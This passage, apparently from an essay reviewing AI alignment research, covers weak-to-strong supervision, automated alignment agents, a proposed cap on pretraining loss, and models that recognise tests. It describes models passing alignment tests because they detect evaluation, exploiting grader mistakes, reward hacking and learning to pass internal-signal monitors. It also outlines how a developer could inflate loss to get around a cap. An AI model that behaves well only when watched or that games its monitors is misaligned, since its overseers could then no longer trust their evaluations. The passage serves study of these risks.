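Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's research into the inner workings of its models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

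The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training generalised poorly and that only their better methods carried over. They worked mainly with older models and a few kinds of dilemma, whereas Lindsey was describing experience with a wider range of problems. Together, the accounts suggest that a better signal is possible, but that developers need separate tests to find out whether they have one.

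### Weak supervisors and strong models

If future models do work that people cannot judge, people will have to train them with feedback that is often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and checked whether GPT-4 did better than the weaker model.

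They measured the share of the gap in performance that the strong model recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% right after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered half of the gap.

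"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4, finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the loss let it disagree with its supervisor when it was confident. This gives the optimistic view of alignment some support, because GPT-4 already had most of the necessary knowledge from pretraining and needed only rough guidance to use it.

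The method worked much worse on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The experiment was also easier than the real problem in one way, because the weak model's mistakes were fairly crude. A stronger model trained on human judgements might learn to predict people's mistakes along with everything else. Reward-seeking becomes dangerous when a model can predict its supervisor's mistakes, because it can then exploit them.

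Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct answers, which a developer would not have when using the same method on work beyond human understanding. A good score in the experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but it doesn't give the developer a way to tell when it has worked.

### Ten measured failures and 92 research proposals

If alignment mainly lacks a measurable task, progress should be fast wherever someone supplies one. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested something like this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), each with a way to measure it. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

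Judging research without a score is harder for models. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance, and one scored below it.

The contrast fits the measurement explanation, though the evidence is thin. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. The models in Wang's test may also have been no worse than the earlier ones. But a large improvement should have been visible, and models had become much better at many other tasks in the meantime, so greater capability did not obviously bring better judgement about safety research.

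The experts' labels are a weaker standard than a transcript or a game result because they record opinions about proposals, and experts often disagree. A model that rated a proposal lower because of a flaw the experts missed would lose a point. Training on such labels could teach a model to predict experts' opinions without making it better at choosing research that works.

The ten failures are also easier than alignment in general, because someone had already identified them and found a way to count them. The comparison therefore favours measurable problems, both because agents could try many ideas against a score and because well-understood failures are likely to have simpler remedies. Measurement makes it possible to search for methods automatically, but the quality of the tests limits what the search can find. In Kutasov and colleagues' experience, a method can lower the score on one test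 without changing similar behaviour elsewhere.

### Would a limit on pretraining loss help?

The dispute over what drives progress matters for proposals to limit AI development. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

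Loss has advantages over compute as a basis for limits, because a company can make a model much more capable with the same compute by improving its methods, and those gains would show up in the loss. A METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase therefore called loss a much better measure than compute, but doubted that it was exactly the right one.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thinks a limit based on loss alone has three drawbacks. It would ignore the effect of reinforcement learning, which raised capability greatly while loss hardly moved. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the argument, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

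*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text that contains one. Outside auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods to detect a subtler version. For example, if one token in a hundred contained some rare feature, and a developer lowered the probability of those tokens from 50% to one in a million, the average loss would rise by 0.13, more than four times the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

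Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company that can't improve pretraining has a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods.

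The o3 experiment supports Kaplan's concern, since the grader gap grew during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. Kutasov and colleagues' results partly answer that concern, because their models' alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning that included safety training. The danger seems to depend more on what reinforcement learning rewards than on how much of it is done. Companies under pressure to replace lost progress might check those rewards less carefully.

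However, Kaplan's point is about a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still favour the limit, because an incomplete rule would slow development somewhat and companies could add to it later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump.

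Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining later sped up again, so a rule aimed only at reasoning would have missed advances from pretraining.

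Every version of the proposal still needs a milestone for understanding and monitoring. Loss is easy to calculate, but nobody has an equally simple number for how well people understand a model. A limit on loss could therefore define precisely when companies must stop but leave unclear when they may start again.

### When a model can recognise the test

Speech recognition and board games had checks that the system could not influence. The words on a recording stay the same whatever a recogniser outputs, and a Go program cannot make a lost position count as a win. A recogniser also cannot do well on a test and then deliberately transcribe worse for customers. These programs had hidden weaknesses, as the attacks on Go programs showed, but they were not concealing them.

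A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on its existing alignment tests. Neel Nanda explains in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal signals during a pre-release audit to make it less aware of the tests.

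A test provides much less evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise it. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned model passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to 83%. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 50.3%, and ten passes in a row would raise it only to about 53%.

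The analogy with earlier capability gaps is therefore weakest for the most important alignment failures. When a driving program hits a parked car in simulation, its developers can see the failure and train on it. If a model behaves well only when observed, its developers see no failure to correct, and the first visible one may come after they have given the model real responsibilities. Ordinary cheating, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, is easier to deal with because people can often find it by checking the work.

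Researchers have some ways to restore an outside check. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, so that behaving well and pleasing the grader required different actions. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal signals instead of relying on what it writes. This is becoming more urgent because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

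Anthropic already runs monitors based on models' internal signals, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Developers also have to be careful about training a model to satisfy these monitors, because it could learn to pass them as it would any other grader. The monitors would then have the same weakness as the tests they were meant to check.
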